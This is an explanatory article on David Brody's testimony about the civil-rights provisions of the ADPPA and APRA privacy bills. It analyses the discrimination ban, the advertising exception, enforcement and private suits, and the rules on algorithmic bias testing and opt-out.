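# David Brody on civil-rights provisions in the federal privacy bills ADPPA and APRA

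## Brody, the two bills and the argument that privacy is a civil right

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA, 2022) and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA, 2024) were bills in the United States Congress that would have set national rules for how companies collect and use personal data. The United States has no general privacy statute, only federal laws that protect particular kinds of data, such as medical records and credit reports. Unlike most privacy laws, both bills would also have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required companies to test their algorithms for bias. Neither bill became law, and a House draft of June 2024 removed the civil-rights provisions from APRA before that bill stalled.

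David Brody, a civil-rights lawyer, testified on both bills before subcommittees of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. His central argument for the civil-rights provisions, which he stated at both hearings, was that privacy rights are civil rights.

### Brody and the Lawyers' Committee

At the time of the hearings, Brody worked for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, where he ran the Digital Justice Initiative as its managing attorney. The committee is a nonprofit founded in 1963 at President John F. Kennedy's request to bring leading lawyers into the civil-rights movement. Brody launched the initiative in 2019, according to the committee's staff biography, *David Brody*. Before that, he worked at the Federal Communications Commission, where he helped write privacy rules for broadband customers.

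The initiative brings lawsuits and lobbies for legislation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's list of cases includes one against the men behind a 2020 robocall campaign that tried to scare Black voters away from voting by mail. Another is against Meta for allegedly steering ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public universities toward white users.

Brody has since left the initiative. When EPIC (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, announced on January 2, 2026 that he was joining its board, it described him as the initiative's founding director and said he had gone on sabbatical. His successor is Leah Frazier, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would have enforced both bills. Weingarten (2025), in *Frazier joins Lawyers' Committee on Civil Rights Under Law*, reported her move in August 2025. CS&S (Code for Science &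 Society, a nonprofit on whose board Brody also sits) gives his present occupation as "nonprofit founder and executive director" but does not name the nonprofit. His views on the legislation have changed little, and in *AI is McDonald's*, Brody (2026) still put a privacy law like ADPPA among the first steps he wanted from legislators.

### The bills from 2022 to April 2024

The idea of putting civil rights into a privacy law was older than ADPPA. Free Press Action (2022), a media-policy group, recalled that it and the Lawyers' Committee had released model legislation in 2019. ADPPA was the first such attempt backed by leaders of both parties. Brody testified on June 14, 2022, when the text was still a draft. On June 21, Frank Pallone, the committee's Democratic chair, introduced it as H.R. 8152 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, and two colleagues (U.S. Congress, *American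 Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022). The full committee approved the bill 53–2 on July 20 at its markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on it.

The committee filed its report on December 30, days before that Congress ended, and the bill never came to the House floor, according to Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker. Large technology companies opposed the bill, as did politicians who wanted a stronger one. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) records that Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "major enforcement holes" in the bill. Ten state attorneys general, led by California's, objected to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. They wanted federal law to set minimum protections that states could strengthen, which the bill would mostly have prevented.

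Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers then wrote the next bill, APRA, together and released their draft on April 7, 2024. Brody testified on it ten days later. All the witnesses at that hearing agreed that the draft was the "best chance" of getting a comprehensive privacy law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) notes. Brody called it "an imperfect but needed bargain".

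### The terms the bills share

Both bills regulate *covered data*, meaning information that identifies a person or can reasonably be linked to one. A purchase history tied to a customer account qualifies even if it contains no name. The duties fall mainly on the *covered entity*, the organization that decides why and how to collect and use the data. A *service provider*, such as a cloud host, handles covered data on a covered entity's behalf. A *large data holder* is a covered entity that exceeds set thresholds for revenue and data volume, and it has extra duties. APRA set the revenue threshold at $250 million a year.

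*Data minimization* limits companies to the data they need to provide a service the customer requested or to serve a purpose on a permitted list. A *private right of action* lets an injured person sue without waiting for a government agency. The *protected characteristics* in both bills' discrimination bans are race, color, religion, national origin, sex and disability.

A practice has a *disparate impact* if it is neutral on its face but burdens a protected group more heavily, whatever the intent behind it. Suppose an online shop charges more to anyone who lives far from a competitor's store. The rule mentions no group, but if stores are scarce in Black neighborhoods, Black customers will pay more on average. If the shop instead programmed its website to show women a higher price, that would be intentional discrimination. Where American law recognizes disparate-impact claims, as it does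 in employment, the business can defend the practice as necessary even after a plaintiff shows a disparity, and the plaintiff can answer that a less harmful alternative would have worked.

Algorithms make the distinction pressing because they rarely need data on race to produce racially unequal results. They use whatever variables predict the outcome, and in a segregated country one strong predictor is postcode, which is correlated with race.

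### How personal data sorts people

Brody (2022), in *Statement of David Brody*, linked privacy to civil rights by arguing that privacy "ensures that who we are cannot be used against us unfairly". He first has to show that companies do use people's identities against them unfairly. His account of how this happens had become more precise by April 2024. Brody (2024), in *Statement of David Brody*, told the subcommittee that an algorithm that searches large data sets for correlations will often mistake the long-term consequences of discrimination for a person's own traits and preferences, even if the company doesn't intend it.

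Some of his examples show the mechanism clearly. Amazon used a hiring algorithm that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Retail websites set prices partly by the shopper's distance from physical stores, so low-income communities of color paid more. His two most striking numbers are about mortgage lending and need more careful interpretation.

One is from The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology. Its reporters, Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner, analyzed more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase loans from 2019. Holding 17 factors constant, including income and debt, they found lenders 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. Banking trade groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which the public version of the federal data omits. The omission is serious because lenders rely on credit scores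 and average scores differ by race. Brody also attributed the rejections to "mortgage approval algorithms". The data record the lender's final decision, so the role of the software is an inference.

Three economists, Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, later used the confidential version of the data, which includes credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. Observable risk factors explained all but one to two percentage points of the racial gap in denials, and the economists thought risk factors missing from their data accounted for at least some of the rest. The two results are closer than they sound, because The Markup's figure is relative. If 5 percent of comparable white applicants are turned down, "80 percent more likely" means a denial rate of 9 percent. Still, the later study has better data, and its results make the 80 percent figure hard to use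 as a measure of discrimination by lenders. They are weaker evidence against disparate impact, since minority applicants were also less likely to get a favorable recommendation from the software, which does not use race as an input.

The other number is the estimate from the University of California, Berkeley, that Black and Latino borrowers pay $250 million to $500 million a year in extra mortgage interest. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace studied loans that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee against default. The lender bears almost no credit risk on these loans, and the guarantors price that risk using a published grid of credit score and loan size relative to the home's value. If two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pay different rates, credit risk should not be the reason. The version published in 2022, which added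 loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, put the extra interest at over $450 million a year.

Bhutta and Hizmo challenged this kind of finding in 2021. A borrower can pay "points" up front in return for a lower rate, so the interest rate is only part of the price. In their sample of federally insured loans, minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. The Berkeley study centered on different loans, so the objection weakens its dollar figure but does not refute it. Brody also told Congress that machine-learning algorithms commonly drive these price gaps, which is hard to square with the Berkeley team's finding that, on the guaranteed loans, the gaps were of similar size at online and traditional lenders.

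### Where federal law stops

Mortgages are also an awkward example because the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already forbid discrimination in home lending based on race, sex or religion. Brody's second premise is that existing statutes leave gaps elsewhere, and he gave the same examples at both hearings. An online retailer could legally charge women more or refuse to sell to Christians. A service provider could legally use a discriminatory algorithm to select workers for recruitment, as long as it was not an "employment agency" under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

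The statutes Brody cited largely support the retail example. Section 1981 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a Reconstruction-era law, guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. It covers only intentional racial discrimination. In *Shaare Tefila Congregation v. Cobb* (1987), the Supreme Court let a Jewish congregation sue under a related provision, but only because the Congress that passed the law had regarded Jews as a distinct race. A Christian turned away for being Christian could not sue on that basis. The other statute, Title II of the 1964 act, covers religion but not sex. It applies to hotels, restaurants, gas stations and places of entertainment, but not to ordinary shops, and whether a website can be a "place" is unsettled.

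Brody narrowed the claim slightly between hearings. In 2022 he said such conduct would be legal "under current federal law"; in 2024 he said it would be legal "under current federal civil rights law". The second version is easier to defend, because consumer-protection law can sometimes prohibit such conduct. His 2024 testimony mentions Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system falsely flagged women and people of color as shoplifters at higher rates. The FTC used its general powers over unfair business practices to stop this. Frazier brought that case, as the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Three New Advocates Join Lawyers' Committee* notes.

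State law fills much of the retail gap. Most states have public-accommodation statutes that cover shops and bar discrimination based on sex and religion. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to all business establishments, and in 2023 a state appeals court let a woman sue Facebook under it over insurance advertisements that she said the company withheld from her because of her age and sex. The Lawyers' Committee filed a brief supporting her. But several states, including Texas and Georgia, have no such general statute.

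The *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* of the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, counts 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws, only two of which explicitly prohibit discriminatory uses of data. In 2024 Brody praised Maryland, which passed its law that spring, for its strong civil-rights protections. He called Virginia's law inadequate. It forbids processing data in violation of existing anti-discrimination law, so it doesn't close any gaps in that law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said in 2022 that the revised ADPPA had stronger civil-rights protections than any state privacy law. Two years later Brody said a federal law had to be at least as strong as the states' laws to justify preempting them.

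The recruiting example is weaker. Title VII defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes to procure employees for an employer, and a company that only sells software may fall outside that definition. But the employer who uses the software remains liable for both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that the vendor was not an employment agency but could be sued as the employers' agent. That ruling came after both of Brody's hearings, and it does not settle whether a service that finds candidates before anyone has applied can be sued.

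It is also uncertain how much ADPPA would have helped workers. According to HR Policy Association's *House Panel Passes Data Privacy Bill* (2022), the bill excluded employee data, including information an employer processes about an employee acting in a professional capacity. A recruiter's profiles of strangers do not seem to be that kind of data, so the exclusion probably would not have applied to Brody's example, but it would have applied to much of what happens to people once they have a job.

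The gap widened in practice in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact rules. The statutes still stand, but enforcement in lending and hiring now depends more on private plaintiffs and the states.

### From the gap to a privacy law

Even if federal law has gaps, Congress could fill them without legislating on privacy, for instance by extending Title II to cover shops, websites and sex discrimination. Brody therefore needs a further argument to conclude that a privacy law must contain an anti-discrimination rule.

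Brody supports the argument partly with history. Both statements quote *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership lists. The case illustrates well how privacy can protect a persecuted group, but it is weaker as legal authority because it restrained a state government and doesn't give anyone a claim against a private company such as a retailer.

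The better argument is practical. Brody says his examples all involve "sloppy or abusive use of personal data", and that if companies collected less of it, many of the harms would not happen or would be much harder to bring about. Data minimization limits what companies collect, while a ban on discriminatory use governs the data they still hold. Together they apply across industries, including ones that no civil-rights statute was written to cover; Brody mentioned online gaming and professional streamers. He compared privacy rules to building codes for the internet in *Securing Privacy Rights to Advance Civil Rights* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview the day after the April hearing.

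At both hearings Brody said that a "Whites Only" sign should have the same legal consequences in pixels as in ink. Posting such a sign requires no personal data, so a law that regulates covered data is not the obvious tool against it. But to act on the sign, an online seller, who cannot see its customers, has to single out the Black ones through information about them or a stand-in such as an address. That makes a data rule a closer fit for online commerce than for a shop on the street. Because this discrimination happens through data, the customer may never learn of it. Brody told Hendrix that algorithms can deny people opportunities "without people even knowing why", and a ban does little for someone who cannot discover that a company broke it.

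## The ban on discriminatory uses of personal data and who could enforce it

Each bill states the ban in a single sentence. Section 207(a) of ADPPA, in the version Congress printed in December 2022, forbids companies to collect, process or transfer covered data in a way that discriminates or "otherwise makes unavailable the equal enjoyment of goods or services" because of any of the six protected characteristics. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), the April draft of APRA, repeats the sentence in section 13(a) and adds "retain" to the list of verbs. It also has a new exception for advertising, which Brody asked Congress to delete.

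### What the ban covers

The ban applies to both covered entities and service providers, so neither a retailer nor the outside firm that sets its prices could escape it simply by blaming the other. Under ADPPA, covered entities include ordinary businesses, nonprofits and telephone carriers, but not government bodies. APRA's draft also left out small businesses, roughly those with revenue of up to $40 million a year that handle data on no more than 200,000 people and do not sell it. That is a large omission for a civil-rights rule, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers restaurants of any size. Brody objected in 2024 that APRA did not cover companies that handle data on behalf of government agencies, which he said ADPPA had covered.

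The ban's verbs can make companies responsible at different stages of handling the data. If a data broker sells a list of Black households to a company that wants to offer them worse loans, both the broker's sale and the lender's use of the list could violate the ban. The phrase "equal enjoyment" comes from Title II of the 1964 act, and it means that a company could violate the ban by charging a customer more or providing slower service, even if it doesn't turn the customer away.

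ADPPA's ban has three exceptions. Companies may use data to test themselves for unlawful discrimination, since a lender cannot find out whether it charges Black borrowers more without knowing which borrowers are Black. They may also use data to diversify "an applicant, participant, or customer pool", as a coding school might to reach more women. Private clubs that are not open to the public are exempt altogether, as they are under the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

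Brody welcomed all three in 2022. He said the provision would preserve free speech because it did not apply to non-commercial activities or private clubs. That slightly overstates the exemption, which covers individuals acting non-commercially but not nonprofit organizations. He also expected the ban to stop companies from targeting or delivering ads by race, sex or religion, and to apply to biased facial-recognition systems and to social media algorithms that recommend creators of color less often.

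### Whether the ban reaches disparate impact

Some of those examples depend on whether the ban covers unintentional discrimination, which section 207(a) leaves open. A shop that installs a facial-recognition system rarely intends it to misidentify Black customers. If the ban covers only intentional discrimination, most biased software falls outside it. The phrase "disparate impact" appears in section 207(c), on algorithm assessments, but not in section 207(a).

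The best argument that the ban covers disparate impact rests on the words "otherwise makes unavailable". The Fair Housing Act has nearly the same phrase, and in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) the Supreme Court relied on it when it held, 5–4, that the act covers disparate impact. The majority reasoned that such wording refers to an action's consequences and not just the intent behind it. ADPPA's drafters wrote seven years later, so a court could assume they knew how the Supreme Court had interpreted the phrase.

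A company's lawyers would answer with section 207(c), since courts usually presume that Congress means something by using a term in one part of a law and leaving it out of another. They could add that section 207(a) has no "business necessity" defense like the one Congress wrote into employment law for disparate-impact cases. They could also cite *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court treated a ban on discrimination "on the ground of" race in federally funded programs as a ban on intentional discrimination only. The housing precedent is closer to ADPPA's wording, so the broad reading seems more likely to win. But companies would have fought over it for years, and one added sentence could have settled the question. In his two statements, Brody praises the bills for requiring tests for disparate impact but does not ask for that sentence.

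In Brody's example, a retailer sets prices by the customer's distance from a store. The customer's location is covered data, the retailer is a covered entity, and a higher price plausibly denies equal enjoyment of goods. But unless the retailer used distance to disguise racial discrimination, a Black customer who paid more would have a claim only if the ban applies to disparate impact.

Even on the broad reading, that customer would have a hard case to win. The customer would have to prove a racial disparity, but the 2012 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Brody cited found that areas with discounted prices had higher average incomes. Income is not a protected characteristic, so the customer would need separate evidence about race. The retailer would also say that it cut prices where competitors were close, which is an ordinary business reason.

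### The exception for advertising

APRA's April draft kept ADPPA's exceptions and added one for companies that advertise or market "economic opportunities or benefits" to underrepresented groups or to "members of protected classes". Brody called the new exception "rife for abuse".

The draft never defined underrepresentation, which depends entirely on context. White people are underrepresented among customers at some shops, and men are underrepresented among students at some colleges. Brody argued that an advertiser could make almost any group look underrepresented by combining several traits and choosing a convenient market for comparison.

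He also argued that the clause allowed ads aimed at a protected class whether or not that class was underrepresented. An online ad aimed at one group is invisible to everyone else. He warned that the clause would permit "whites only" retail ads and "men only" ads for financial services.

The second argument is stronger because it follows from how American law uses the term "protected class." Laws against race discrimination protect people of every race, and the draft defined the classes only by referring to its list of characteristics. White people are therefore members of a protected class in that sense, although the term sounds like a name for minorities. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) described the clause as covering ads to "underrepresented populations" and left out the words about protected classes, which makes the clause sound much safer than it was.

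Brody's vagueness argument against the advertising exception could also be made against the diversity exception, which he had welcomed in both bills. A shop with mostly Black customers could claim that ads shown only to white people "diversify" its customer pool. But the diversity exception applies only to data used *for the purpose of* diversifying, so a court could reject a pretext. The advertising exception depended on the kind of ad and its audience, regardless of the advertiser's purpose.

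Suppose a furniture chain advertises a 20 percent discount and has a social network show the ad only to white users. Under ADPPA, both the chain and the network process covered data in a way that keeps Black customers from getting the lower price, so the ban applies unless the chain can honestly claim the diversity exception. The ban would be harder to apply to an ad with no special offer, because anyone can still visit the website and buy the furniture. Brody answered that ads are often the main way people discover a product online. Under APRA's draft, the chain could argue that the ban does not apply because a discount is an economic benefit and white people belong to a protected class.

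Brody's testimony gives a real example of such targeting. Naviance, a college-admissions program used by about two-thirds of high schoolers, let colleges choose the race of the students who would see their ads, and some universities advertised only to white students. The three universities he named are public, however, and both bills exempted state bodies, so the ban would probably not have applied to them even without the advertising exception.

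### The case against Meta

Brody compared the conduct that the clause would allow with the conduct for which the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act. The department filed the case on June 21, 2022, the same day that Pallone introduced ADPPA. It made three main allegations:

- Meta let advertisers use characteristics such as race, religion and sex to decide who could see housing ads.
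- Meta offered a tool that found new users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and the tool took protected characteristics into account.
- Meta's own delivery algorithm relied partly on those characteristics when it chose which eligible users actually saw an ad.

Meta settled at once and agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act. It also agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads and to build a system that would narrow the gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it.

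The comparison fits the first allegation well but the third less well, because a delivery algorithm can skew an audience without the advertiser requesting it. The exception also would not have made Meta's conduct legal. APRA's draft preserved other agencies' powers under other laws, so the Justice Department could still have sued over housing ads. The exception would have done its harm in retail and other sectors that no strong federal statute covers, the ones Brody most wanted the bill to reach.

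### The case for an advertising exception

Brody acknowledged that the clause might be "well intentioned", and civil-rights law has a tradition of targeted outreach. Federal rules required owners of government-assisted housing to identify the groups "least likely to apply" and advertise to them. *What You Need to Know about the Trump Administrations Attack* (2025), from the civil-rights policy group PRRAC, gives as examples placing an ad in a Black-owned newspaper and telling a disability organization that a waiting list has opened. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) traces such rules to 1972. The housing department proposed repealing them in June 2025.

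This precedent supports outreach but not exclusion. Anyone can buy a Black-owned newspaper, and a building owner who advertises in one still advertises elsewhere, whereas a targeted online ad can be the only notice anyone gets.

APRA's clause would have been most useful for grants advertised to Black business owners. If a grant is open to everyone and the funder shows extra ads to Black owners because few of them apply, ADPPA's diversity exception would cover the ads. If only Black owners may apply, that exception would not apply because there is no pool to diversify. The funder would then have to argue that a grant is not a "good or service", and it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, whereas APRA's clause would have protected the ads.

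In June 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against the Fearless Fund, an Atlanta venture-capital firm whose grant contest was open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court found that the contest probably violated Section 1981, the Reconstruction-era law on equal rights in contracts. The new exception would not have protected the grant, so it would have given such programs little practical help while creating the risk that Brody described. A narrower clause could have permitted extra outreach as long as the advertiser also made the offer known to everyone else. Brody wanted the new exception deleted, and the diversity exception would still have covered most legitimate outreach.

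### Enforcement by the FTC and the states

Both bills would have made the FTC the main enforcer of the ban. A violation would have counted as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, for which the agency can seek civil penalties of around $50,000 per violation. ADPPA would also have created a Bureau of Privacy at the agency within a year. State attorneys general could have sued companies in federal court for injunctions, damages and penalties, unless the FTC was already suing the same company over the same violation.

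Section 207(b) of ADPPA, which APRA's draft copied, would have required the FTC to share any information it obtained about possible violations of the ban with any federal agency that had power to act on it. Evidence about a mortgage lender could go to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and evidence about a landlord's screening software to the housing department. The FTC would also have reported to Congress each year on what it had shared. This duty would help least in the cases Brody used to justify the ban, such as an online shop charging women more, because no other federal agency is likely to have authority over the shop and the FTC would have to bring the case itself.

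Brody called ADPPA's public enforcement "reasonably good" in 2022. His main worry was the FTC's funding. In 2024 he told the subcommittee that Congress had underfunded the agency for decades and that a new bureau without new resources would leave privacy enforcement "hamstrung from the get-go".

### Private lawsuits

Brody's sharpest criticism of ADPPA concerned its private right of action. He was commenting on the June 2022 draft. The committee changed several of the provisions he discussed before it reported the bill, and APRA made further changes.

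| Brody's objection in June 2022 | ADPPA as reported | APRA draft, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People must wait four years to sue | Two years | No waiting period |
| No statutory, punitive or nominal damages | Unchanged | Unchanged for discrimination claims |
| A company gets time to "cure" a violation before a suit for an injunction | 45 days, once per violation | 30 days, except for a "substantial privacy harm" |
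| Nobody may ask a company for money until certain conditions are met | Only lawyers' demands, until 60 days after notice to the FTC or the state | Dropped |
| A complaint must contain a set sentence or the person loses the claim | Only lawyers' letters that request payment; the plaintiff can comply and refile | Dropped |
| No suits over data minimization | Unchanged | Unchanged for the general rule |

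The reported text fixed the drafting errors Brody had identified. He had pointed out that a literal ban on asking for money would stop customers from requesting refunds and businesses from sending invoices. He had also warned that one person's failure to use the "magic words" in a letter could forfeit the rights of an entire class.

Section 403(e) of the reported bill lists the provisions that people could enforce in court, including the discrimination ban in section 207(a). A victim of discrimination could therefore have sued, unless the company was small. The bill barred private suits against firms that had less than $25 million in revenue, handled data on fewer than 50,000 people, and did not earn most of their revenue by transferring data. Only the FTC and the states could have enforced the ban against those firms.

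The missing statutory damages matter because online discrimination often costs each victim very little. Under the bills, someone who pays eight dollars too much for a stapler can recover eight dollars in damages, while a successful plaintiff under California's Unruh Act gets at least $4,000. Both bills let courts award attorney's fees, which makes small claims more practical, and they were more generous than Title II of the 1964 act, which offers no damages. But Brody's point was about deterrence, and refunding a few dollars to the few customers who sue would do little to deter a large company.

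Brody was less convincing on the right to cure. He argued that it added nothing to existing law, because a claim for an injunction already becomes moot if the company stops the conduct and there is no risk of recurrence. But courts apply a demanding test to a company that stops after being sued, requiring it to prove that the conduct will not return. Under ADPPA, the company only had to show that it had fixed the violation and promise in writing not to repeat it. The provision was therefore a concession to business, which is a better reason to object to it than redundancy.

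### What APRA improved and what it took back

The Congressional Research Service (2024) highlighted that APRA's draft let people sue as soon as the law took effect. For discrimination claims, the more important change was to forced arbitration. Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. ADPPA would have overridden such clauses only for minors and for claims about gender-based or partner violence or physical harm. An adult who alleged racial discrimination could still have lost the right to go to court by accepting such terms. APRA's draft let individuals refuse arbitration if the violation caused a "substantial privacy harm", a term that Brody said included harms from discrimination.

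Brody also said that APRA had "backtracked" from ADPPA, which let people sue over the special limits on sensitive data, such as health information. APRA removed that right for the collection, processing and retention of such data. Neither bill let individuals enforce the general data-minimization rule. These gaps in enforcement weakened his larger argument for combining privacy with civil rights. If limiting data collection prevents discrimination, as he maintained, victims needed a way to enforce the limits as well as the ban.

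### The business case against private suits

Business groups opposed the private right of action in both bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has long argued that privacy suits mainly enrich lawyers, and that companies settle weak claims because losing a class action could ruin them. Illinois's biometric-privacy law lends this argument some support. It sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion in a case over employees' fingerprint scans. ADPPA's drafters took the concern seriously enough to require the FTC to study how demand letters affected insurance rates and new companies.

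The Illinois example is a poor guide to these bills, however, because neither offered fixed damages for discrimination. Companies would still have had to pay to defend themselves, and a disparate-impact case can require costly statistical evidence. Brody replied in 2022 that procedural hurdles would not lower those costs. He said the hurdles would trip up ordinary people but not skilled lawyers, and that restrictions on asking for money would make it harder to settle a dispute without a lawsuit.

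In 2024, Brody defended individuals' right to sue on historical grounds. He argued that communities of color could not rely on the government to defend their rights, which is why "practically every major civil rights law" lets individuals sue. The April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact enforcement has strengthened his argument, because a ban that only federal agencies can enforce depends on who runs those agencies.

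For advertising, though, a right to sue might not have been enough. Both bills sent private suits to federal court, where a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management* (2025), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by a woman who said apartment companies had used Facebook's tools to hide housing ads from older users. It held that not being shown the ads had not injured her in the way federal courts require. A Black customer excluded from a "whites only" ad could face the same obstacle, even with ADPPA's ban in force and APRA's exception deleted.

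## Testing algorithms for bias and opting out of automated decisions

A company that runs a scoring program can find out whether race played a part because it has the records of everyone the program scored, which a rejected applicant does not. Both bills therefore required companies to examine their own algorithms and report to the FTC. APRA's April draft also let people opt out of having an algorithm make certain decisions about them. Brody supported both the testing and the opt-out, but in 2024 he asked Congress to rewrite the testing rules.

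### How ADPPA's testing rules worked

Section 207(c) of ADPPA requires large data holders to conduct an *impact assessment*, a yearly review of an algorithm in use. It also requires developers of any size to conduct a *design evaluation*, a review of an algorithm before its release. A company is a large data holder under ADPPA if it meets the same revenue threshold as in APRA, handles data on more than five million people, and handles sensitive data, such as health or income records, on more than 200,000.

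The yearly duty starts within two years of enactment. It applies when a large data holder uses an algorithm in a way that poses a "consequential risk of harm". Congress added that phrase in July 2022 to limit the duty to important uses. R Street Institute's *Marking Up Momentum*, a commentary by a free-market think tank, noted that its exact meaning was unclear. The assessment must cover six things:

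- how the company designed the algorithm and what methods it uses
- its purpose and proposed uses
- the data it processes, including any training data
- its outputs
- whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose
- what the company has done or will do to reduce potential harms

The last item contains the civil-rights rules. It covers harms to minors, harms in access to public accommodations or to housing, jobs, credit and similar opportunities, and disparate impact by protected characteristic or political party registration. Party registration is an odd addition because the ban on discriminatory uses of data does not cover it. A company would have to report how it was reducing a disparity between Democrats and Republicans even though it could legally leave that disparity in place.

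Brody praised APRA, which copied this list, for requiring companies to test explicitly for disparate impact. But its wording only requires a company to describe the steps it takes to reduce disparate impact, not to measure the disparity or report a number. A careful company would have to measure the disparity to know which steps to take, but others could write only that they had removed postcodes from their models.

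The design evaluation applies to anyone who "knowingly develops" an algorithm that uses covered data to further a *consequential decision*, a term ADPPA does not define. Before releasing the algorithm, the developer must review its design, structure and inputs to reduce the risk of the same harms.

Companies must send both kinds of report to the FTC within 30 days of finishing them and give them to Congress on request. Publishing a summary is optional, and companies can remove trade secrets and other confidential information from anything they make public. The FTC may exempt low-risk algorithms from the yearly assessment. It must also study the reports and recommend legislation to Congress.

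ADPPA would also limit how the FTC could use the reports. The agency could use information it learned only from a company's filing to enforce ADPPA and existing consent orders, but not other laws. It could therefore use a filing in a case under ADPPA's ban but not in one under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it also enforces against many lenders. It is unclear how this limit fits with the FTC's duty to pass evidence of discrimination to other agencies. A lender would argue that its filing had to stay at the FTC.

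### The definition Brody called "critically broken"

APRA's April draft repeated these rules almost word for word. It kept "consequential risk of harm" as the trigger and did not require independent auditors. The important changes were a new right to opt out and a new definition of *covered algorithm*, which determines what software the rules cover.

| | ADPPA | APRA draft, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
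| Kind of process | One "that uses" the listed techniques | Any computational process, "including a process derived from" the listed techniques |
| Listed techniques | "machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence techniques" | "machine learning, statistics, or other data processing or artificial intelligence techniques" |
| Minimum complexity | Other techniques must be "of similar or greater complexity" | None |
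| Role in decisions | "makes a decision or facilitates human decision-making with respect to covered data" | "makes a decision or facilitates human decision-making by using covered data" |

Both definitions then give similar examples, such as deciding who gets a product or ranking the information a person sees.

The word "including" in APRA's definition makes the biggest difference, because it turns the list of techniques into examples. A process can qualify without using any of them, whereas ADPPA's list limits its definition. If a shop sorts a spreadsheet of customers by their last purchase to decide who gets a coupon, APRA's draft would cover the process, but ADPPA would not because it is much simpler than machine learning.

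Brody said the new definition would "sweep up any computational process", meaning any use of a computer. This slightly overstates it, because the process must still use covered data and contribute to a decision. He also worried that basic software would need impact assessments, but those still applied only to large data holders whose algorithms posed a consequential risk of harm, so the shop's coupon list would not need one. The definition would have caused more trouble in the new opt-out section, which was not limited to large data holders or to algorithms that posed such a risk.

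### The right to opt out

Section 14 of the APRA draft applied to any entity that used a covered algorithm to make or facilitate a consequential decision. The draft defined this as a determination or offer, including an advertisement, that uses covered data and affects access to housing, employment, education, health care, insurance, credit or a public accommodation. The entity had to tell each person how the algorithm worked and what outcomes were possible, and let that person opt out.

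The draft excluded small businesses from the definition of "covered entity", but section 14 used the broader word "entity", which included individuals. Read literally, the section required a landlord with one apartment to offer an opt-out before using a spreadsheet to compare applicants' incomes with the rent. The drafters probably did not intend this, but it shows why Brody's objection to the definition mattered.

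Brody listed the opt-out among APRA's "key improvements" over ADPPA. But the draft had a serious gap because it did not specify who or what would decide after someone opted out. Another section barred companies from denying service to people for using their rights, so a lender could not close an application because the applicant had opted out. The lender could still apply a cruder set of rules, though, and the applicant might do worse.

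Andrews reported in *How the proposed APRA could impact AI* that Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports wanted the bill to explain more clearly how companies would notify people and how people could appeal. The draft let the FTC issue only guidance on these questions, not binding rules, and Brookman feared that the requirements could remain unclear for five to ten years.

### Brody's replacement

Brody also objected that the testing rules did not properly separate companies that build algorithms from those that use them. A bank that licenses a scoring model would have to describe a design process and training data it might never have seen. The model's developer would have to reduce harms without knowing who would apply to the bank. Brody said companies in either position could struggle to comply.

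He recommended that Congress revise or replace the rules along the lines of section 102 of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023). The organization had published this model bill in December 2023 with endorsements from the NAACP and the National Urban League, among others. It calls the company that builds or substantially modifies an algorithm the *developer* and the one that uses it the *deployer*. Section 102 works as follows:

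1. Before releasing an algorithm or making a material change to it, the developer and the deployer each consider whether it could plausibly cause harm. A company that finds no plausible harm records that finding and can stop there.
2. If harm is plausible, each hires an independent auditor. The developer's auditor examines the design, the training data and whether the developer took reasonable steps to find less discriminatory alternatives. The deployer's auditor examines the planned use and the data the deployer will put in.
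3. Every year, the deployer considers whether the algorithm plausibly caused harm. If it did, an independent auditor reports how far it produced unequal effects on protected groups, how the auditor measured them and, if known, what caused them.
4. The deployer sends the developer a summary of the assessment within 30 days. Once a year, the developer compares the algorithm's performance in use with its performance in testing and decides whether it needs changes.
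5. Both companies send their full reports to the FTC and publish summaries on their websites. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

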